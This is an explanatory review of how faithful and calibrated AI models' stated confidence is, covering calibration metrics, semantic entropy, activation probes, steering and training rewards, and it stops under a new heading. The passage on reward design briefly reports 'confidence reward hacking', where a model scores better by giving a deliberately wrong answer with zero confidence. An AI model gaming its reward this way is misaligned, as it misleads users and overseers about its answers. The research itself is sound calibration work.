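# Faithfulness and calibration of natural-language reports of AI system outputs

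## What a report about a model's answer says, and what it can be checked against

People use large language models, which are programs that continue text, to answer questions. The answers often include comments about themselves, such as "I'm about 80% sure", "it might also be Lyon" or "I don't know". Such a comment is a natural-language report on the model's output. The model may write it, or a second model may write it after reading numbers from inside the first. How far anyone can rely on these reports depends on their calibration and faithfulness. Reports are calibrated if the confidence they express matches how often the answers are correct, and faithful if they match the model they describe. A report can have either property without the other, and it is easy to mistake a measurement of one for evidence of the other.

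### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling routine picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

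P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Because the routine picks tokens at random, one question can produce several answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. At low temperature the routine picks the most likely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Asking the question many times and counting the replies gives an estimate of the model's answer distribution.

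A model turns input text into token probabilities through a stack of processing steps called layers (24 to 36 of them in small models). At each token position, every layer passes a vector of numbers to the next, called the activation or, in many papers, the hidden state. Activations can hold information that never appears in the text the model writes, so researchers try to read them directly.

### What a report can contain

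The simplest report is a claim, such as "the capital is A". A report can also name alternatives, which are other answers the model considered or might have given. It can state a confidence, as a percentage or in words like "probably". It can also abstain, meaning it gives no answer. One sentence can combine several of these. For example, "Probably A, possibly B or C" makes a claim, states a confidence in it and names two alternatives.

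When a second model writes the report, it takes the first model's activations as input. One such reporter, the activation oracle, is trained to answer questions about activations. Another, the natural language autoencoder, pairs a model that describes an activation with one that rebuilds the activation from the description. In both cases, the model being described is called the target model, and the report can contain the same four kinds of content.

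### Three checks

Suppose someone asks a target model which city an obscure treaty was signed in, and samples 20 answers. City A comes up 12 times, City B five times and City C three times. The correct answer is City B.

One can check a report against the world. By that standard, "Probably A, possibly B or C" does badly because A is wrong, though it includes the right answer, and "Certainly A" does worse.

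One can also check the report against the model's answer distribution, regardless of the truth about the treaty. "Probably A, possibly B or C" is a good summary of 12 samples of A, five of B and three of C. "Certainly A" leaves out the eight samples out of 20 that gave other answers, so it is neither faithful nor right. "Certainly B" would please the person who asked, but it describes this model poorly, because the model gives B one time in four. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes the uncertainty a model expresses in words from its uncertainty over meanings, and traces overconfident false answers to a gap between the two.

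The remaining check is against the internal computation, and it can't be done just by reading the report. "Probably A, possibly B or C" might come from the same internal state that spreads the samples over three cities, but a writer with no access to that state could produce the same words by knowing that people confuse these three places. Causal faithfulness therefore requires more than a match. The internal state has to produce the report, and changing the state has to change the report. If an experimenter altered the activations until most samples came out as C, a causally faithful report would shift to C as well.

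*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) shows how a model's stated confidence can be useful without drawing on anything private to the model. Podolak and Verma had DeepSeek R1-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, state a confidence at the end. They then gave only the reasoning text to a separate reader model. The reader model produced very similar confidences, which were about as reliable as DeepSeek's own. Podolak and Verma infer that the stated confidence may merely summarise the alternatives already written out in the reasoning. The result removes the need to assume a hidden signal but doesn't rule one out, since two different processes can produce the same number.

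### Scoring the report and not the model

A stronger model gives more correct answers, and reports on it tend to look better for that reason alone. An experimenter can remove this effect by keeping the model, questions, answers and correctness labels fixed and changing only the reporter or the method that produces the confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) does this to compare five confidence methods on one task. Even with a fixed target, some methods also change which answer the reporter gives, so the reporter's accuracy needs to be reported separately from its calibration.

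When a reporter reads activations, the comparison also needs a baseline without access to them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) define privileged information as information that is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. As a baseline, they gave a describing model only the target's input text and the question. On the factual benchmarks from earlier work, this baseline did about as well on average as the best activation-reading method, or better. High accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a description draws on the target's internal state.

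### Measuring confidence against outcomes

A small example with ten answers makes the usual measures of confidence easier to follow. Five answers have a stated confidence of 90%, and four of these are correct. The other five have a stated confidence of 60%, and two of these are correct, so overall accuracy is 60%.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

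ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. In practice, confidences take many values, so researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal-width bins, commonly 10 or 15, and treat each bin as a group.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. The four correct answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 60%, the two correct answers contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

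AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer's confidence is higher in 12 of them, tied in ten and lower in two, so AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

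Now replace the reporter with one that attaches 60% to every answer.

| Measure | 90% and 60%, as above | 60% on everything |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The second reporter is perfectly calibrated, but its reports give no indication of which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields an ECE of zero. A low ECE alone is therefore little evidence that the reported confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

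The Brier score catches the difference because it contains both qualities. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over groups. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies depart from overall accuracy, and so how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy p and equals p(1 − p). The first reporter gets 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, and the constant one gets 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The first reporter scores better because its resolution more than offsets its calibration error.

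Something similar happens with real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 factual and mathematical questions. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The stated confidences stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, much like the constant reporter's. Anyone choosing by ECE would have taken the less useful signal. The models had at most seven billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones, but the flaw in ECE does not depend on model size.

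ECE has further weaknesses. It changes with the number of bins, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that uniformly high confidence can make it deceptively low where accuracy is high. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a two-input example to show that ECE is also discontinuous, so a small change in confidence can change it sharply. In a similar case, a model always gets one question wrong and another right. Confidence of 50% on both gives an ECE of zero, but 49% on the first and 51% on the second, which is slightly more informative, gives 0.49. An honest forecast can also have a worse ECE than an uninformative one. In a case from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probability of each event has a measured ECE of at least one third, while the ECE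 of a constant 50% forecast shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows.

A reporter's high AUROC over a mixed set of questions may come from recognizing which questions are hard rather than from assessing the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a reporter that bases its confidence only on question difficulty. It has perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. In the treaty example, such a reporter would report the same confidence whether the model had answered A, B or C. A test of whether confidence depends on the answer therefore has to compare different answers to the same question.

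When a system can abstain, its accuracy means little without its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. If the system in the worked example answers only where its confidence is 90%, coverage falls from 100% to 50% and accuracy on the remaining answers rises from 60% to 80%, but the system also withholds two correct answers. The constant reporter can't improve its accuracy this way because it gives every answer the same confidence, and dropping half its answers at random leaves the expected accuracy at 60%. Farquhar and colleagues account for coverage by computing accuracy on the most confident share of answers at every possible cut-off and summarising the whole curve.

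### Estimating intrinsic confidence

To check a stated confidence against the answer distribution, researchers need an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, which is the confidence shown in its behaviour or probabilities rather than its words. There are three common ways to estimate it, and each gives only a proxy.

Token probability takes the least computation. It is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, often taken as a geometric mean so that longer answers don't score lower just for their length. The result depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers and their correctness labels fixed for five models on four datasets, and measured the token probability of each answer in different contexts. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question, and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the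 answer, along with a request for a probability. Rescaling would not fix this, because the ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. A model's probability for an answer is therefore defined only for a given context.

A second difficulty is that a model divides its probability among wordings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". It can therefore look uncertain about the answer when it is uncertain only about the phrasing.

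Sampling avoids part of this problem. One asks the question repeatedly and uses the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence, which for the treaty gives 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. With only 20 samples, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the long-run share of A could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. This evidence would not show that a report putting A at 70% is unfaithful.

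Free-form answers rarely repeat word for word, and before counting them one has to group them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced a measure built on this step, semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. The procedure samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question; a language model makes that judgement. It then adds up the probability of each group, or simply counts its members, and computes

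semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

If all 20 samples name the same city, the entropy is 0. An even three-way split gives 1.10, and the treaty example's split of 12, five and three gives 0.94. The entropy does not show which city is the most common answer. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. The grouping can go wrong, though. Asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups, so the entropy included a difference that hardly anyone asking the question would care about.

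For some models, agreement among sampled answers predicts correctness remarkably well. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question in over 650 evaluations. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Where 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was correct about 70% of the time. They argue that if it were correct only 60% of the time in such cases, a model could lower its prediction error by shifting some probability away from it, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. This argument assumes that the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will divide. It therefore gives no reason to expect good calibration when answers follow a long chain of reasoning, or when a model's later training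 rewards something other than accurate prediction. In the experiments, calibration was often poor in both situations, and the models were not always overconfident. Base models that reasoned through grade-school arithmetic almost always had the right majority answer, but the majority was slim, so agreement understated their reliability.

Errors that a model repeats every time are a worse problem for anyone who treats agreement as evidence of truth. If the model in the treaty example had answered A in all 20 samples, its intrinsic confidence would have been 100% and its answer would still have been wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated such errors by drawing 15 more samples for each wrong answer and keeping the cases where all 15 agreed with it. Semantic entropy distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, effectively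 at or below chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. The varying errors became rarer in larger models of the same families, but the consistent ones did not. These results don't count against agreement as a measure of the answer distribution, but they do mean that a report can match that distribution perfectly and still repeat every mistake the model makes consistently.

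### Reading and changing activations

A probe can estimate the same signals from the target's activations. It is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression. The researcher runs the target over many questions, records the activation at the last token of each, labels each question with some property (for instance, whether the target answered it correctly) and fits the classifier to predict the label from the activation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses semantic entropy as the label, so the probe can estimate from one activation a quantity that would otherwise require many samples.

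A probe's success shows that the activation contains information that predicts the label, but not that this information is private to the model, because activations also encode the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written a word, whether sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually passed their threshold after about 5% of the model's layers. At that depth, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe in nine of 11 cases. The best probes deeper in the network outperformed the word classifier, although picking the best of 21 depths somewhat inflates their scores.

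A stricter comparison replaces the word classifier with another model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a target model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. Over whole test sets, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models agreed on which questions they got right about three quarters of the time or more, so a probe that tracked one model's correctness would also mostly track the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, the target's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. This is modest evidence that a model's activations hold privileged information about its correctness, but it comes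 from classifiers, not from what a model writes about itself. The advantage may vanish when models make the prediction themselves. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B, shown the questions and answers, judged the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did.

A probe also doesn't show whether the target uses the information. Steering tests this by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Researchers have used it to make models more careful, for example. To test whether a report is causally faithful, the experimenter steers the state that the report is supposed to describe and checks whether the report changes accordingly. This test needs a control, because a large enough vector in any direction may disturb the text. If a random vector of the same length changes "probably A" to "probably C" just as often,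 the change is not evidence of where the report came from.

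## A model states its confidence as a percentage

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it for a number. This works even when the model's developer keeps the token probabilities private, and a number is easier to score than a phrase like "fairly sure". But the model generates "80%" one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

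In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave models a proposed answer and had them judge whether it was true. They measured confidence from token probabilities, which were well calibrated for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to write out its confidence. Many later researchers asked for confidence in the prompt instead of training the model to state it. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models prompted this way were overconfident, giving numbers near the top of the scale whether or not their answers were right. Agreement among sampled answers was a better guide to whether an answer was right.

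### The same answers, measured differently

Researchers have disagreed about whether stated confidence is better than token probability. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. Kim and Kang show how much the result can depend on the measurement.

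Kim and Kang kept the answers and their stated confidence fixed while changing the text placed before each answer. The stated confidence came from the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. They also varied how they combined the probabilities of several tokens, the rule for marking an answer correct, and the formula for estimating ECE.

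The text before the answer had the most effect on how stated confidence compared with token probabilities. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, clearly better than token probabilities after just the question and the word "Answer:", but worse than token probabilities after the original prompt. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing this text moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of the gap after the bare question (0.145). The ECE gap moved by 0.287, against an average gap of 0.304. Under each measure, the better signal switched in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same kind of shift.

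Under ECE, the result also depended on how often the model was right. The token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in all 20 combinations after the original prompt. The original prompt usually made them better calibrated where accuracy was above 50%, but never where it was below 50%.

Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which was responsible. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's text to the start of the model's reply hardly changed the AUROC gap. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, took the gap from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token probability. The full confidence prompt then took it to 0.055. Two researchers who both leave confidence out of the prompt can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one of them asks for a short guess.

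The other choices had smaller effects, though not all were negligible. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Changing how token probabilities were combined moved the gap by about 0.05 to 0.06, and changing the ECE formula moved it by at most 0.027. When the models chose from lettered options, which signal had the better AUROC never changed, but the plain prompt in that test already asked for only a letter. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and recommend measuring the token probability under the prompt that will be used in practice.

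In a separate test of models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, a correct answer in the dataset's standard form received 11.4 percentage points more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer. Across the datasets, the reference answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 22% of pairs it received less. Wording could therefore change the stated confidence about twice as much as correctness did. The models also gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. The prompt never identified the source of the answer, so this gap may reflect agreement with what the model would have said anyway rather than a preference for its own text.

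### Where the number comes from

A confidence percentage that shifts with the wording of an answer might still come from a definite internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, looked for that state, mainly in the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They asked when the model computes its confidence and whether it is more than a restatement of token probability.

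The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). It ends with a colon, and the model writes the class after it. The activation at any position depends only on the text up to that position, and the line break comes before the request. If the model computes its confidence only on request, there should therefore be no confidence signal at the line break for an experimenter to change. If it computes its confidence while processing the answer and stores the result, the line break is a natural place to look for it.

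Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model using the difference between its average activations for the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. The same procedure worked best at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the final colon, which is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, which served as a control.

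Kumaran and colleagues next tested whether the activation at the line break could restore confidence by itself. They first replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered confidence to the lowest class. Putting back the original activation at the line break, at layer 25 only, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while the same repair at the control position recovered none. They also left the answer intact and replaced only the activation at the line break with an average, and this partly disrupted the ratings.

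Kumaran and colleagues tested whether an activation at the line break carries confidence in the answer or only the answer's content by swapping activations between questions. Inserting an activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the opposite swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which replaced the content just as thoroughly.

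Finally, they traced the signal's route by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one position draws on earlier ones. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed the digit in about 20%, at earlier layers. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct link between the line break and the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the signal can reach the colon by other routes in that prompt, through the more than a hundred tokens in between.

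The experiments are good evidence that the rating is causally connected to a state that exists before the model is asked for a rating. They don't show that this state is the only source, since restoring it brought back only a quarter of the confidence. Calling the computation automatic is also a little strong, because the prompt opens by mentioning an answer that the model "previously provided", which might itself encourage some evaluation. The main pattern held for a 0–100 scale, two other datasets and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which reasons in text before it answers, patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but overwriting it had no effect. Probes found the same information near the end of the written reasoning, so the model may have had a second copy to use.

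Kumaran and colleagues computed six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and variance. Together these accounted for 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the activation at the line break accounted for a further 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token did not affect the rating. The model's stated confidence is therefore more than a restatement of its token probabilities. The extra information gave no visible advantage in recognizing correct answers, since stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

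### Two directions at nearly a right angle

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why stated confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. They fitted two linear probes to the activations of small open models. The accuracy probe predicted how often the model would solve a question in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution. The confidence probe predicted the model's confidence rating, using activations from a prompt that asked only for the rating and told the model not to solve the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%.

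A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector of their own, which points in the direction along which the predicted property increases. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how closely they line up:

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) ÷ (|w₁| × |w₂|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the two probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which is an angle of about 88 degrees. Moving an activation along the confidence direction therefore changes the predicted rating but barely changes the predicted accuracy.

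In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the result means only that the probes share little beyond chance. Miao and Ungar confirmed this with sets of ten directions for each property, whose average angle (76 to 80 degrees) was close to that of random sets (79 degrees). Readings along orthogonal directions can still be correlated, just as height and weight have perpendicular axes on a graph even though tall people tend to weigh more. Miao and Ungar tested for such a correlation and found a weak one. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets of readings was 0.40 at one layer and mostly between 0.23 and 0.36 at the others.

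They then tested a prompt that asks for both a rating and a solution. This time they computed the confidence direction as the difference between average activations for high and low confidence, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. With the rating-only prompt, the two directions were somewhat aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26 (75 degrees). With the joint prompt, the cosine fell as low as −0.63 (129 degrees), so activations associated with higher stated confidence tended to point away from those associated with success. Steering the rating under the joint prompt also reduced the model's accuracy.

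Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect", but the reversal only shows how a request to do both tasks affects the model's state. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so their set-up can't show the effect of written reasoning.

Their correction keeps the two tasks apart. In one run, the accuracy probe reads the activation at the end of the question and predicts the model's chance of solving it. In another, the model only rates its confidence, and a steering vector pushes the rating towards the probe's prediction. The strength of the push differs from question to question. Miao and Ungar set it using a curve, fitted on separate questions, that relates steering strength to the average rating. On the MATH dataset of mathematics problems, this had the following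 effect on ECE:

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise the gain as four to seven times, which doesn't quite match these figures, but the improvement is large for every model. It is less clear what this shows about the model's own reports, because the corrected number comes from the probe and the steering makes the model write it. Miao and Ungar don't compare this method with printing the probe's prediction directly, which would take less work and might be just as well calibrated. The probe also makes its prediction before the model answers, so it can identify questions the model tends to get wrong but not which particular answers are wrong.

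### Whether the two accounts conflict

A model can accurately report an internal state that is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. This explains most of the apparent conflict between Kumaran and colleagues, who describe stated confidence as "sophisticated self-evaluation", and Miao and Ungar, who describe it as largely detached from accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues asked which internal state produces the number, which is a question of causal faithfulness. Miao and Ungar asked whether that state matches the model's chance of being right.

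Another difference is that Miao and Ungar read activations before the model had answered, while Kumaran and colleagues read them just after a particular answer. The right angle that Miao and Ungar found might therefore be absent at the line break after an answer, where the model has that answer to evaluate.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the request to choose. A probe at the same position predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probe directions had a cosine of −0.01, so the directions for correctness and for something close to confidence are also nearly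 at right angles after the answer.

Results from four models that answered without written reasoning support this. Kumaran removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether a model would keep its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The model's evaluation of its answer does contain more than token probability, but these results suggest that much of the additional 38% in the earlier experiments may have concerned whether to keep the answer, not whether it was right.

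That reading combines results from different models and question formats, and one of Kumaran's measurements fits it poorly. In Gemma 3 27B, the model from the line-break experiments, the direction for high stated confidence had a cosine of about 0.80 with the direction for high token probability, and token probability does track correctness. In Gemma 4, the cosine was only 0.35 to 0.48. How separate confidence and correctness look inside a model therefore depends on the model and on how one defines the directions, so the near-right angle may not hold generally.

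A model's confidence in a finished answer also differs from its tendency to continue a line of reasoning instead of backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares steering directions for the two in models that reason in text. The direction for continuing moved stated confidence by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 9. The confidence direction, when used to lower the rating, moved it by more than two points in almost every group of answers.

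### Rewarding a calibrated number

If stated confidence isn't firmly tied to correctness, training might tie it there. Developers commonly teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model's stated confidence q also counts:

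reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward works out as

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q equals p, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, and 0.20 if it states 100%.

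Some penalties do not work for this. Suppose we replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard way to score probabilities. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, which is more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and reports that it arises in experiments on practical datasets. The Brier penalty avoids the problem because it is never larger than the 1 point that a correct answer earns.

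Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would see questions it couldn't answer with certainty. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science. As a further comparison, they trained a second model to judge the answers of a model trained with the ordinary reward.

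| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

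With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was useless. The model was 63% accurate, and its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are exactly what it would have got by writing "100%" after every answer. The figures on the other datasets fit the same pattern. The Brier penalty prevented this and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point.

The benefit only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.68 against 0.69, so the model's confidence still helped separate better answers from worse ones. But ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, so a stated confidence of 80% no longer reliably meant that about 80% of such answers were correct. On a new kind of question, a user could rely somewhat on the ranking but would need fresh data with known answers to find out how accurate the percentages are. The low ECE on HotpotQA may also be partly due to the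 missing paragraphs, since the model could learn to lower its confidence whenever the evidence was visibly incomplete.

Others have varied the training signal. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, train stated confidence to match a signal from the model's sampled answers. The signal is the share of correct answers, adjusted for how varied the wrong ones are and how often the model declines to answer. They report better calibration on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, with no loss in the model's ability to answer questions.

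All of these methods use correctness as at least part of the target, so the reported confidence can differ from the model's answer distribution. Suppose a treaty was signed in City B, but a model names City A in all 20 samples. A reward based on outcomes favours low confidence in A. Reporting low confidence would usefully warn the person asking, but it would not accurately describe how consistently the model gives that answer.

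## A forecasting model's stated probability compared with its internal signal

If a model is right only 70% of the time when it states a probability of 90%, it may have no better estimate, or it may have a better internal estimate that its stated probability doesn't reflect. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, argue that a better estimate exists inside the model. They mainly study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis trained from the open model Qwen3-8B to forecast news events. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons in text, and gives an answer with a probability.

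Eternis and the interpretability company Goodfire conducted the study jointly. Goodfire's agent platform, Silico, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the authors say they reviewed and edited the designs, findings, scripts and text. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico as a product, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that activations contain more information than a model's words.

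### Questions about events after training

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset built from news reports and described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). One language model read an article and wrote up to three questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model discarded unclear questions and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. Over 40% of the selected questions at first contained the answer. Rewriting and rejection fixed or removed about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest. A model trained without this clean-up became worse at forecasting.

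The dates are the main protection against leaked answers. Qwen3's developers released its weights in April 2025, the training questions stop that month, and the test questions resolve between May and August 2025, so the model can't have learned the outcomes in training. It could still find them in news articles, so Chandak and colleagues took the articles from fixed monthly snapshots and used only those from at least a month before the resolution date. Live web search is less safe because publishers update old pages. News outlets also report some events late, so a model with web search looked for the earliest date on which each test question had an answer. After a manual check, 302 of the 1,000 test questions remained.

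Some articles still name the correct answer a month ahead, for instance when an event is already scheduled. Sarfati and colleagues found that Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

### Better calibration with the same ranking

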